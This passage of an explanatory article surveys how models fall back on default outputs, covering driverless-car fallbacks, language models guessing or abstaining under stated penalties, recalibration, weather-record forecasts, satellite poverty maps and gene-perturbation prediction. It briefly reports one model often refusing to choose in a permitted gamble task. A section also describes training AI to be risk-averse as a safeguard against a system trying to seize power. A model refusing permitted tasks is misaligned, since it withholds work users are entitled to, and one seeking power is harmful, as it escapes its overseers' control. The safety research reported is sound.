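A backlog like this can build quickly. If a team can answer 10 requests a minute and an outage raises arrivals from the usual 8 a minute to 20, 300 cars are waiting after half an hour, and a new request takes another half hour to answer. The penalty for abstaining has risen for every car, but a threshold set on an ordinary day doesn't reflect this. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong action, the threshold should fall from 0.8 to 0.4 if the penalty for abstaining rises from 0 to 2.

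Moving out of the way can be dangerous too. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged the person during a later maneuver. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, records that Cruise then recalled its software because a car might try to pull over after a collision when it should stay where it was. Engineers had designed the fallback behavior involved in the Waymo and Cruise incidents, and neither company attributed its incident to a collapsed prediction. But since stopping was harmful in one case and moving in the other, a single fallback action may not be safe in every situation.

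For a multistep task, a developer needs to check the fallback in each kind of situation where it might begin. The system must also be able to carry out the fallback without the information it has lost. For example, a car can't safely pull over if the collapsed output comes from the network that locates the curb.

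## Language models that guess or abstain

Collapsed outputs can be hard to recognize in a language model's text. If you ask for the biography of a little-known person, a model may write a fluent page of invented details that looks as specific as a correct one. Kang, Wallace and colleagues argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) that such answers follow a default, much like the drift toward a constant output that Katie Kang earlier found in image and text classifiers.

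### The blind guess

Engineers usually pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then finetune it on a smaller set of examples to teach it how to respond. Some finetuning examples are unfamiliar, meaning that they look like the others but depend on facts the model never learned in pretraining. The model has trouble learning the right response to each of these, but it can still reduce its training loss by finding the response, or mix of responses, that does best across all of them. Kang and colleagues call this the "blind guess". It is the optimal constant solution (OCS) for the unfamiliar examples alone. Suppose 10% of the finetuning questions are unfamiliar and all of those have the label "I don't know". The blind guess would then always be "I don't know", even though the OCS for the whole set would rarely be.

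The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, starting with MMLU, a set of questions with four answer options, A to D. They finetuned one model on examples whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. For another, they kept the familiar examples the same but made the target letter B for half of the unfamiliar ones and C for the other half. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter. The second model's approached 50% each for B and C, even when the right answer was A or D.

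In an experiment on TriviaQA, researchers measured how unfamiliar each question was by sampling 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones. A model finetuned only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A model finetuned with the label "I don't know" on unfamiliar examples gave that response more often instead. A third model had just as many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen examples, and its responses didn't vary with familiarity. The effect therefore depends on which examples have the label, not just how many.

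In the third type of test, reinforcement learning, the model tries responses and receives rewards. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. In one version abstaining also lost 3 points, and in the other it scored 0. A random guess among four options has an expected score of

0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75

This is better than −3 but worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, models in the first version increasingly guessed at random, while those in the second increasingly abstained.

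These tests support the account well for one old model on narrow tasks. Kang and colleagues note that the account describes completely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar to a model.

### Conservative reward models

Checking every response during reinforcement learning is often too slow or expensive, so developers train a reward model to score responses. A reward model also makes a blind guess when a statement is unfamiliar. It gave high scores to unfamiliar statements, including false ones, when all its unfamiliar training examples were correct statements, and low scores when those examples were all false.

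Kang and colleagues expected overestimates to do more harm, because a language model that receives high rewards for invented facts will learn to invent more. They therefore built a conservative reward model, which tends to give unfamiliar claims low scores, by training it on responses from the same pretrained model it was built on. The pretrained model makes most of its mistakes on unfamiliar topics, so the unfamiliar training examples mostly had low rewards. The standard reward model was trained on GPT-3.5 responses, which could include true statements that the reward model could not verify.

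The table shows the average share of true facts in biographies and plot summaries by the finetuned models.

| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on example texts | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The language model produced about the same number of true facts with either reward model, so the gain came from leaving out false ones. However, the same automated fact checker labeled the reward models' training data and graded the final texts, so its mistakes could have raised the conservative model's score.

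### Penalties in the prompt

In those experiments, the rewards and penalties were part of the training. A user of a finished model can only state them in the prompt, and models have often failed to act on them. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested models with a rule that gave no points for a correct answer and deducted one for a wrong answer. Refusing was always the best choice, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time.

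The models in this test, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could do the necessary arithmetic. When the researchers replaced the science questions with a choice among four boxes, one of which held a prize, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time under the same rule. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* reports that the researchers read 100 outputs of each kind and found expected-value calculations in 95 of those about boxes but only 4 of those about questions. One model put its confidence at 95% and still judged a penalty of 8 points too large to risk, although answering had an expected score of 0.55.

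In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten later models, mostly smaller or cheaper versions such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Their test, RiskEval, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points for a mistake. The model must also state the probability that its answer is correct, called its verbal confidence. The questions came from GSM8K (school-level math), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, very difficult expert questions).

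The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On HLE, GPT-5-nano's average confidence was about 51%. With a penalty of 10, the threshold for answering is 91%, so it should usually have abstained. Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. The table shows some results on HLE for penalties of 10 or more, with scores divided by one plus the penalty.

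| Model | Average confidence | Score with the model's own choices | Score with the threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

On HLE, the threshold improved all ten models' scores, but every score stayed below zero, the score for always abstaining. The models scored poorly partly because they failed to act on their confidence, and partly because that confidence was too high. On GPQA Diamond, where the models were better calibrated, nine of the ten had a positive average score across all penalties with the threshold.

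The basic prompt may have encouraged answering by requesting the model's best answer, but adding an explicit instruction to abstain when confidence was too low made almost no difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found the same pattern in 11 models, including the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. With penalties of up to 100 points, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

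### Training with a penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues think language models guess because the usual reward in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Their alternative, Reinforced Hesitation, deducts λ points for a wrong answer but still gives 0 for "I don't know".

They first trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ = 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones.

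Larger penalties made training less predictable. With λ = 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at one point, but later on only about 10%. With λ = 20, it ended up abstaining on everything, possibly because a model with a 15% error rate would average −2.15 points by always answering and could easily improve its score by always abstaining. Once it never answers, it no longer gets the rewards that could teach it which puzzles it can solve.

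The researchers also trained the larger Qwen3.5-4B on competition math problems. The last two columns below follow from the published rates.

| λ in training | Correct | Wrong | Average score if a mistake costs 1 | Average score if a mistake costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Compared with the model trained without a penalty, the λ = 10 model gives up about three correct answers for each mistake it avoids. That is worthwhile if the penalty for a mistake is 10 points, but not if it is 1. However, of the five penalties the researchers tried on these problems, only three were best handled by the model trained with that penalty.

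To avoid needing a separate model for each penalty, Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model with varying penalties and stated the current penalty in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but only by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. A model trained on the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better. They suggest that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training, so the model learned a policy close to the best one for the average penalty. Using Qwen3-14B, Terven and colleagues compared a reward that followed the threshold in the prompt with a fixed reward. They couldn't establish a consistent gain from the first, but each training run used only 504 questions.

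Separate models can also work in sequence. The most cautious one tries each problem first, and if it abstains, the next most cautious one tries. On the math problems, a sequence of four models got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong. Adding the model trained without a penalty raised these figures to 90.0% and 10.0%, which is worthwhile only if each mistake deducts less than about 0.46 points.

### Asking for help at a certain loss

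Language models can also ask for help too often. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), models could either answer a multiple-choice question or consult an expert. A correct answer from either source earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0, but consulting also deducted points as a fee and for the wait. If the expert is right 80% of the time and the deductions total 0.1 points, consulting raises the expected score when the model's own chance of being right is below 70%.

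At the highest penalty for waiting, 1.5 points, a model should never ask the expert, because even a correct expert answer leaves it with at most −0.5 points, while a wrong answer of its own scores 0. All seven open-weight models in the main experiment still asked, on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. Four of them asked more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points, when the penalty rose from 0 to 0.1. The expert's reliability also had little influence. When its stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95% and there was no penalty for waiting, the rate of asking changed by between −4 and +6 percentage points, although it should have risen by 42 to 72.

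You et al. turned off the models' reasoning mode and left out models that almost always or almost never asked for help when it was free, so these rates don't describe language models in general. In a broader survey of 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, 28 clearly asked for help more than 5% of the time at the highest cost, and 16 clearly asked more than half the time. These totals don't show how any particular model behaved.

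These errors are the opposite of those in RiskEval, where models answered when they should have abstained, so a general tendency toward caution or boldness can't explain both results. In both tasks, the models' choices changed too little with the payoffs in the prompt. Their default was to answer in RiskEval and often to ask in the other task.

Calculating the expected scores for the models helped only partly. In a version without questions, which stated all the probabilities and costs, the seven models chose the better action 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. When the prompt also gave the expected score of each action, they did so 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. But in tests of three models on real questions, adding a table of scores usually made their own answers less accurate. Finetuning reduced the average loss from bad choices by 59% to 87%, but also made the models less consistent across situations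 where consulting had the same expected score.

Moving the decision outside the model avoided these problems. In a separate task with eight models, You and colleagues kept each model's and the expert's answers fixed and used a simple expected-score rule to choose between them. The rule scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. It did no better when it used the model's confidence on each question than when it used only the model's average accuracy.

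### Confidence that barely changes

A model's answers can vary from question to question while its verbal confidence stays nearly the same. This is also a form of collapse, since the confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. In You and colleagues' study, one model, Gemma-4-E4B-it, had a corrected confidence of 0.516 on every question. So with an expert who is right 64% of the time, the external rule consults on every question if the penalty for consulting is below 0.124 points and on none if it is higher.

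Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, measured verbal confidence in eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On two sets of questions, the models' accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%, but their median confidence was always between 80% and 100%. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was closer to that confidence range.

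Larger models can have this problem too. In RiskEval, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next had an average confidence of 93% on HLE and 94% on GPQA Diamond, although its calibration error was almost four times as large on HLE. GPT-5-nano was less confident on HLE, averaging 51% compared with 68% on GPQA Diamond, so the problem isn't universal.

Recalibration can make such numbers more accurate, but some methods, such as temperature scaling, can bring a probability closer to 50% without ever taking it across. Dividing the log-odds by 100, for example, turns a confidence of 95% into 50.7%. If a model is right 22.4% of the time and its confidence is always above 50%, the average error must stay above 27.6 percentage points. Shen measured 28.3 points after temperature scaling for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had this accuracy on one set of questions. Platt scaling can move a probability across 50% because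 it also adds a constant to the log-odds. On the other set of questions, it reduced the same model's calibration error from 49.7 to 2.2 percentage points.

Neither method changes how confidence ranks the answers, so, as Shen proves, the achievable combinations of coverage and selective risk stay the same. After Platt scaling, Qwen2.5-0.5B's confidence was still higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 52% of the time, counting ties as half. The scaled confidence scores are mostly close to the model's average accuracy of 34%, much like a constant prediction of that rate.

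Isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps, can merge different confidence levels. On average it reduced about 20 levels to 5, and in the worst cases to one. With only one level, a system must answer every question or none. Ranking answers more accurately requires information that the original confidence score lacks. Terven and colleagues' selector, for example, learned to judge correctness from the question and the proposed answer.

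### Attitudes to risk in late 2026

When a prompt states the odds, some recent models come close to maximizing expected value. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller guaranteed amount. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent at 10 tokens, but the guaranteed amounts were whole numbers, so an estimated switching point of about 9.5 counts as neutral. For OpenAI's full-size models, the estimate rose from 7.57 with GPT-4.1 to 9.49 with GPT-5.6.

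Other models were more cautious, especially when choosing for someone else. When choosing for a human, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 switched at about 8.0 tokens and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at about 7.8, while GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 9.5. Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. Opus 5's choices also depended more on how the researchers presented the options. The figures show that Opus 5 was less stable than the other models, although the paper's text describes it as more stable.

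The models also became more cautious as the stakes grew. As the expected value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to accepting about 8% less than the expected value in exchange for certainty. For Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the reduction they would accept rose from about 5% to 15%. A test with small amounts would therefore underestimate how cautious these models are with larger ones.

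These results don't establish whether the same models would abstain correctly on a hard question. In the gambles, the model is told the probability of winning, but when it answers a question it has to estimate its own chance of being right. The earlier comparison between boxes and science questions showed how much this difference can matter. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent.

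### Risk aversion at much larger stakes

Some researchers want to deliberately train AI systems to be cautious, as a safeguard in case the systems' goals conflict with their developers' goals. A system that strongly prefers a likely, modest gain to an unlikely, enormous one should be more willing to cooperate for payment than to try to seize power. But developers can train it only on small gambles, so its caution has to carry over to stakes far larger than any in its training data.

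The target in this research is an agent with the utility function u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), where x is in dollars. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) calculate that such an agent values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38. Because its utility has an upper limit, it would value a 50% chance of any prize at no more than about $69, whereas a risk-neutral agent would value a 50% chance of $1 billion at $500 million.

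In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, a workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether this caution carries over. They trained Qwen3-8B on small gambles and tested it on gambles up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, the model chose the safer "Cooperate" option about 2% of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to around 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52%, and directly adjusting the model's internal activity to 39%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution carries over partly, but not consistently enough to be a reliable safeguard.

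Dhoot and colleagues tried a less direct method. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to respond as if it were always in the prompt. The training data included no choices in the test's format. They then changed the format further, for instance by replacing numerical probabilities with words or asking the model to divide a budget freely. On two Qwen models, the best of twelve versions chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original format. On two Gemma models, however, the older methods did as well or better.

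Some failures again looked like default responses. When the budget task removed the list of options, models trained on the original format often repeated their usual answer template and put the whole budget into the gamble. The character-trained version of Gemma-4-31B, by contrast, was too cautious every time on gambles close to the point of indifference. A model that always takes the safest option would do well on the "Cooperate" test, so the researchers also include gambles that the target agent should accept.

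## Muted predictions in weather, poverty maps and cell biology

Networks that predict quantities can also fall back on a default, producing muted predictions that are closer to the average than the true values are. Muted predictions underestimate record high temperatures, overestimate the wealth of poor villages, and make genes with strong effects look unimportant. Both unfamiliar inputs and ordinary training on familiar ones can cause this.

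### Two causes that look alike

One cause of muted predictions is reversion, the drift toward the optimal constant solution (OCS) that Kang and colleagues found on OOD inputs. The other is ordinary shrinkage. A network trained with squared error minimizes its expected error by predicting the conditional mean, the average outcome among cases with the same input. Outcomes vary around that average because of factors missing from the input, so even ideal predictions vary less than outcomes do.

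The amount of shrinkage depends on R², the share of the variance in outcomes that the predictions account for. If m(x) is the conditional mean of y, the line that best predicts m(x) from y has the slope

Cov(m(x), y) / Var(y) = Var(m(x)) / Var(y) = R²

In the earlier flood example, the river's level had a mean of 2.0 m and a standard deviation of 1.0 m. The daily forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.8 m, so R² is 0.64. On days when the river rises above 3.5 m, its level averages 3.94 m but the forecast averages 3.24 m, a shortfall of 0.7 m. On days when it rises above 4.5 m, the shortfall grows to about 1.0 m. This happens even though the forecasts are ideal and no input is unfamiliar, because picking days by their outcome favors those on which the river happened to exceed its forecast.

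To tell the causes apart, you can group the days by forecast instead. With ordinary shrinkage, the river averages 4 m on days with a forecast of 4 m. If unfamiliar conditions halve the signal, a forecast that should have been 4 m comes out as 3 m, and the river averages 4 m on days with a forecast of 3 m.

The poverty maps described below are a clear case of ordinary shrinkage. Researchers disagree about how much each cause contributes to muted weather predictions, and in cell biology there is some evidence for both causes.

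### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Governments rely on forecasts to decide when to warn people about dangerous heat, cold or wind. If a forecast underestimates how extreme the weather will be, they may issue too weak a warning or none at all.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European weather centre ECMWF. The AI models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The researchers collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which a place on land broke its own 1979–2017 record for that month. The 2020 cases included about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately.

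Over the whole year, most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES, but HRES did better on record-breaking events at almost all lead times. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as an implicit cap on forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. Fischer told Carbon Brief that the result was a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*).

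Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (October 2026) that the comparison was between different kinds of forecast. The AI models had been trained with squared error, so they forecast the mean of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates a single possible outcome. As the flood example showed, a mean reaches extreme values less often than individual outcomes do.

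This explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but not why HRES had smaller errors on the records that occurred. If the town received one simulation a day, drawn at random from the correct distribution, the simulations would exceed 3.5 m on the right number of days, but often on the wrong ones. On the days when the river exceeded 3.5 m, the simulations would average 3.24 m, the same as the mean forecasts, and their typical error would be larger than that of the mean forecasts. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. Wessel and colleagues found that the HRES forecast was above the average of ECMWF's physics ensemble for more than 80% of heat records, whereas a random member would be above it about half the time.

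The choice of reference data may account for part of this advantage. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against HRES-fc0, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against both references. Two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on ERA5's temperature records when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when scored against HRES-fc0. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either reference.

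Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the problem of selecting cases by outcome, so they also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record. HRES still did better. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues looked only at heat records that both kinds of model had forecast correctly, the ranking again depended on the reference. They also point out that errors can grow with the record margin even for an ideal mean forecast, as they do for the river. The temperature results are therefore weak evidence of a cap, but the wind results are harder to attribute to these problems.

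A local record may not be an unfamiliar input for a global model, because a temperature that is new for London may resemble weather from elsewhere in the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because similar extremes had occurred in other regions.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also suggests that the AI forecasts still contained a signal. After every model was recalibrated in the same way, the AI models had no significant disadvantage on extremes. Recalibration can stretch muted forecasts but can't recover information that a collapsed forecast lacks. However, Van Velthoven and colleagues note that this method fits the recalibration to the same data it uses for scoring, so forecasters might not achieve the same gains on future records.

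### Ensembles and heat records

Comparing ensembles avoids the mismatch between a mean and a single simulation. Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, made 12 hours to five days ahead. They counted how often a record high exceeded the forecast of every member of an ensemble. In those cases, someone relying on that ensemble would have seen no sign of the record.

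| Ensemble | Heat records above every member |
|---|---|
| ECMWF physics ensemble | 39–45% |
| Physics ensemble after statistical correction | 9–16% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% |

The physics ensemble missed so many records partly because its spread was too narrow, especially on the warm side. A standard statistical correction closed the gap on this measure, but the corrected ensemble then predicted records too often. Three days ahead, the number of records that occurred was 72% of the number it predicted, compared with 97% for WeatherNext 2 and 148% for the uncorrected physics ensemble.

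These results use HRES-fc0 as the reference. The AI ensembles' advantage was smaller at 5,778 weather stations, where they completely missed 50% to 52% of records and the physics ensemble missed 62% to 63%. Against ERA5, the physics ensemble scored better on records at some times of day. HRES-fc0 and ERA5 often differ on which events are records. For 2022, HRES-fc0 contained about 796,000 heat records and ERA5 about 623,000, but only 317,000 were in both.

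Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind records from the same year. The study's main score penalizes both missed records and false alarms. When forecasts were scored against ERA5 two days ahead, the AI ensembles' penalties were 18% to 34% lower than the physics ensemble's for heat and 34% to 41% lower for cold. Ten days ahead, they were 2% to 10% lower for heat and 9% to 17% lower for cold.

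Much of the improvement for heat came from cases where no record occurred, which accounted for about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement two days ahead. Fewer false alarms make warnings more useful, but they don't show that a model is better at forecasting the records that do occur. The evidence for cold is stronger. For cold records broken by more than two local standard deviations, WeatherNext 2's average penalty was about half that of the physics ensemble (0.38°C versus 0.74°C). There were 203 such cases, compared with 28 for heat, though neighboring cases often belonged to the same weather event.

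The two October studies provide evidence against a general cap on AI temperature forecasts, but not independent evidence from different years. Wessel and colleagues also say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

### Wind, cyclones and rain

The results for wind were mixed. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' study, three of the four AI ensembles had penalties 16% to 19% lower than the physics ensemble's when forecasting wind records two days ahead. The fourth, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, had penalties 29% higher. Ten days ahead, two of the three that had done better lost their advantage on records broken by a wide margin.

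Before ordering an evacuation for a tropical cyclone, officials need to know where the storm will go and how strong it will be. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the storm's position better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics ensemble's estimates were closer to the reference. An official relying on FGN could therefore warn the right towns but expect weaker winds than they will face.

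Training toward the mean doesn't easily explain this error, because FGN's training objective scores a whole distribution at each location. Chalumeau and colleagues suspect that the model is still influenced by ERA5, which itself underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Muted training data can therefore produce muted predictions without reversion or ordinary shrinkage.

AI models also tend to forecast too much drizzle and too little heavy rain, according to *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026). If a model puts a storm in slightly the wrong place, standard losses penalize it twice, once where it predicted rain and once where the rain fell. Spreading the rain thinly over both places reduces the penalty. ERA5 has the same bias, which adds to the problem. A city that relies on such forecasts may fail to prepare for a flood.

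The most direct evidence that unfamiliar inputs cause problems comes from withholding extreme events during training. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI weather model trained without the strongest cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms, the most powerful kind. Unlike a local heat record, such a storm had no close equivalent anywhere in the training data. It is still unclear whether current ensembles can forecast cyclones or rainfall beyond anything on record, partly because such events are too rare for large tests.

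### Poverty maps

In many poor countries, researchers estimate wealth from satellite images because household surveys are expensive. Muted estimates can affect where an agency sends aid and which programs it continues to fund.

Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, use the phrase "One Map, Many Trials" for their goal, a single wealth map that can serve many studies of aid. They trained networks on images of about 69,000 survey locations in 30 African countries. The outcome was the International Wealth Index, which scores households' possessions from 0 to 100. To measure shrinkage, they fitted the line

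predicted wealth = k × true wealth + m

to locations outside the training set. A slope k of 1 would mean no shrinkage, and the average slope was 0.79.

If the average score is 30, a village with a true score of 10 gets a predicted score of 14.2 on average, and one with a true score of 60 gets 53.7. An agency that sends aid to every village with a predicted score below 12 would miss many of the poorest. Sending aid to the lowest-scoring fifth instead would avoid this, because uniform shrinkage doesn't change the villages' ranking.

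The slope is close to the networks' R² of 0.74 to 0.76, which is what ordinary shrinkage would produce. The researchers also chose the test locations at random from the same surveys, so the images were familiar. Reversion could make the shrinkage worse in a country without surveys, but this experiment doesn't test that.

Shrinkage also makes aid look less effective. Suppose a program raises average wealth from y₀ to y₁. The map shows a gain of

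(k × y₁ + m) − (k × y₀ + m) = k × (y₁ − y₀)

so a true gain of 5 points appears as 3.95. A funder that requires a gain of at least 4 points would cancel a program that had met the target.

The simplest correction is to subtract m from each prediction and divide by k. This restores the average difference between groups but increases the errors for individual villages. If the predictions are ideal conditional means with an R² of 0.75, the correction increases their mean squared error by a third. The corrected map is therefore better than the original for measuring the effect of aid but worse for estimating the wealth of a single village.

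Pettersson and colleagues also propose Tweedie's correction, which depends on how common similar predictions are. Their formula is

corrected prediction = [ŷ + σ² × (slope of log p at ŷ)] / k

where ŷ is the original prediction, σ² is the variance of the errors and p is the density of the predictions. The slope of log p is positive where predictions become more common as they rise and negative where they become rarer.

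This formula can't have produced the results in the paper. With k set to 1, as in the experiments, the remaining term moves predictions toward the most common values, which increases the shrinkage. Suppose the predictions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30 and a variance of 150, and the errors have a variance of 50. The formula changes a prediction of 15 to 20. Subtracting the term instead gives 10, the same as the linear correction. The paper also specifies separate densities for places with and without aid, but the term would then average to zero in each group and leave the estimated effect of aid unchanged. The researchers' code probably subtracts the term and uses one density for all places.

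In simulations with known effects, both corrections worked well. The table compares them with no correction, a training loss that penalizes errors in particular wealth groups, and a method that needs new survey data.

| Method | Slope of estimated against true effects | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.535 | 0.48 |
| Different training loss | 0.641 | 0.37 |
| New survey data for 10% of cases | 0.985 | 0.19 |
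| Linear correction | 1.008 | 0.05 |
| Tweedie's correction | 0.995 | 0.04 |

The gains were smaller on real data. For average wealth by region, Tweedie's correction raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and reduced the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points. The researchers also compared the wealth of places that had received World Bank or Chinese aid with that of places that had not. The correction reduced the average gap between the map's and the survey's estimates of this difference from 0.69 to 0.57 points. This comparison tests whether the map can replace a survey, but it doesn't establish the effect of aid, because donors don't choose locations at random.

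Both corrections assume that aid changes the predictions in the same way as other differences in wealth do. If a program gives people phones or refrigerators, which don't appear in satellite images, the map may show zero gain, and dividing by 0.79 can't correct that.

### Predicting responses to unseen gene perturbations

Biologists want to know which genes would make good drug targets, but they can't test every gene in every type of cell. In a typical experiment, they reduce the activity of one gene (a perturbation) and measure how the activity of thousands of others changes. A model trained on some perturbations predicts the results of others, so a lab can choose which to test next.

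Many such models suffer from mean collapse, in which their predictions stay close to an average response. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (Piao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that often only 1% to 10% of the measured genes respond strongly, so the others dominate the squared error. Suppose a gene's activity rises by 2 units after 5% of perturbations and stays the same after the rest. If the model can't tell which perturbations matter, it minimizes its squared error by predicting a rise of 0.1 every time. A lab that relies on the model could overlook a promising target because the predicted effect is tiny, or pursue a false lead because the model predicts small changes in genes that don't respond.

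A model can score well on a common accuracy measure while predicting changes in gene activity poorly. Gao (2026), in *The Delta Gap*, tested GEARS, a widely used model, on 509 unseen perturbations. The correlation between its predictions and the measured activity of all genes was 0.977, mainly because most genes hardly change. For the changes themselves, the correlation was only 0.076, compared with 0.267 for predicting the average change from the training data every time. When Gao added a reward for predicting the changes to the model's training, the best version reached 0.218, still below the score for predicting the average.

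Unfamiliar data can also make a model rank cases in the wrong order. Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026), in *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?*, predicted the strength of a perturbation's effect from gene activity measured afterward. Features from Geneformer, a model pretrained on cell data, were somewhat informative about new genes in the same experiment (R² = 0.15). In two other experiments, predicted and true ranks were negatively correlated (−0.14 and −0.27), so the model tended to rank weaker effects above stronger ones. Such a ranking would mislead a lab more than a collapsed prediction, which provides no ranking.

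The clearest evidence on distance from the training data is in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026). The paper examines the decoder of a model called STATE, the part that turns a description of the cells and the perturbation into a predicted response. It tests the decoder with three encoders, which supply the description of the cells, on four types of human cell. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured changes. "Far" perturbations are those whose measured response had a cosine distance above 0.5 from every response in the training data.

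| Predictor | All unseen perturbations | Far perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Average training response | 0.257 | 0.073 |
| Decoder with scGPT encoder | 0.337 | 0.071 |
| Decoder with SE-600M encoder | 0.374 | 0.093 |
| Decoder with Tahoe-x1 encoder | 0.438 | 0.140 |
| Linear models on the decoders' inputs | 0.367–0.398 | 0.140–0.159 |

The researchers traced the problem to the decoder's first attention layer, which adds nearly the same vector to every cell's representation. The vector's direction identifies the perturbation. Accuracy hardly changed when they used the training data to estimate between 4 and 32 directions, out of a possible 328, and restricted the layer's output to those. The decoder therefore has few ways to represent a response unlike those it has seen. This resembles Kang and colleagues' account, in which unfamiliar features fit poorly with a network's weights.

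However, a low score on far perturbations doesn't prove that the predictions collapsed. A decoder that confidently predicted the wrong specific response could score as badly as one that predicted the average training response. The researchers also identified far perturbations by their measured responses, so the selection problem from the weather dispute applies too. Even an ideal model would tend to do poorly on cases chosen because their outcomes were unusual.

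A lab can't measure that distance before running the experiment, so Zhang, Huang and colleagues replace the measured response with the predicted one:

distance = the minimum over training responses of [1 − cosine similarity to the predicted response]

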